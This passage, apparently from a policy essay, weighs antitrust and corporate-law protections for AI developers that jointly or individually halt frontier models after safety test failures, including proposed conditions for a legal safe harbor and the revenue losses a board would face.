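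The argument for protection is stronger for contracts and joint action. The business judgment rule does not excuse a broken promise to a customer or protect a company from the Sherman Act. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead writes that a company's chief lawyer faces the prospect of years of litigation, triple damages, follow-on class actions and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. He warns that this risk could deter clearly beneficial cooperation.

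The case for new legislation is strongest for joint halts, because companies can mostly fix their contracts themselves. Joint halts are also where the public has the most to lose from a mistake. A defensible law would require a government body to approve each agreement, limit it to models with similar test failures, publish the reasons and end the protection after a fixed period. Developers would still have to decide independently about prices and other products.

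For a company acting alone, a safe harbor would not remove the largest deterrent, which is the loss of revenue and customers. Even with complete immunity, the directors in the 90-day example would expect the company to lose $6.6 billion in revenue and perhaps a quarter of the halted model's customers. A board willing to accept those losses would probably not be deterred by the prospect of a shareholder suit it was likely to win.
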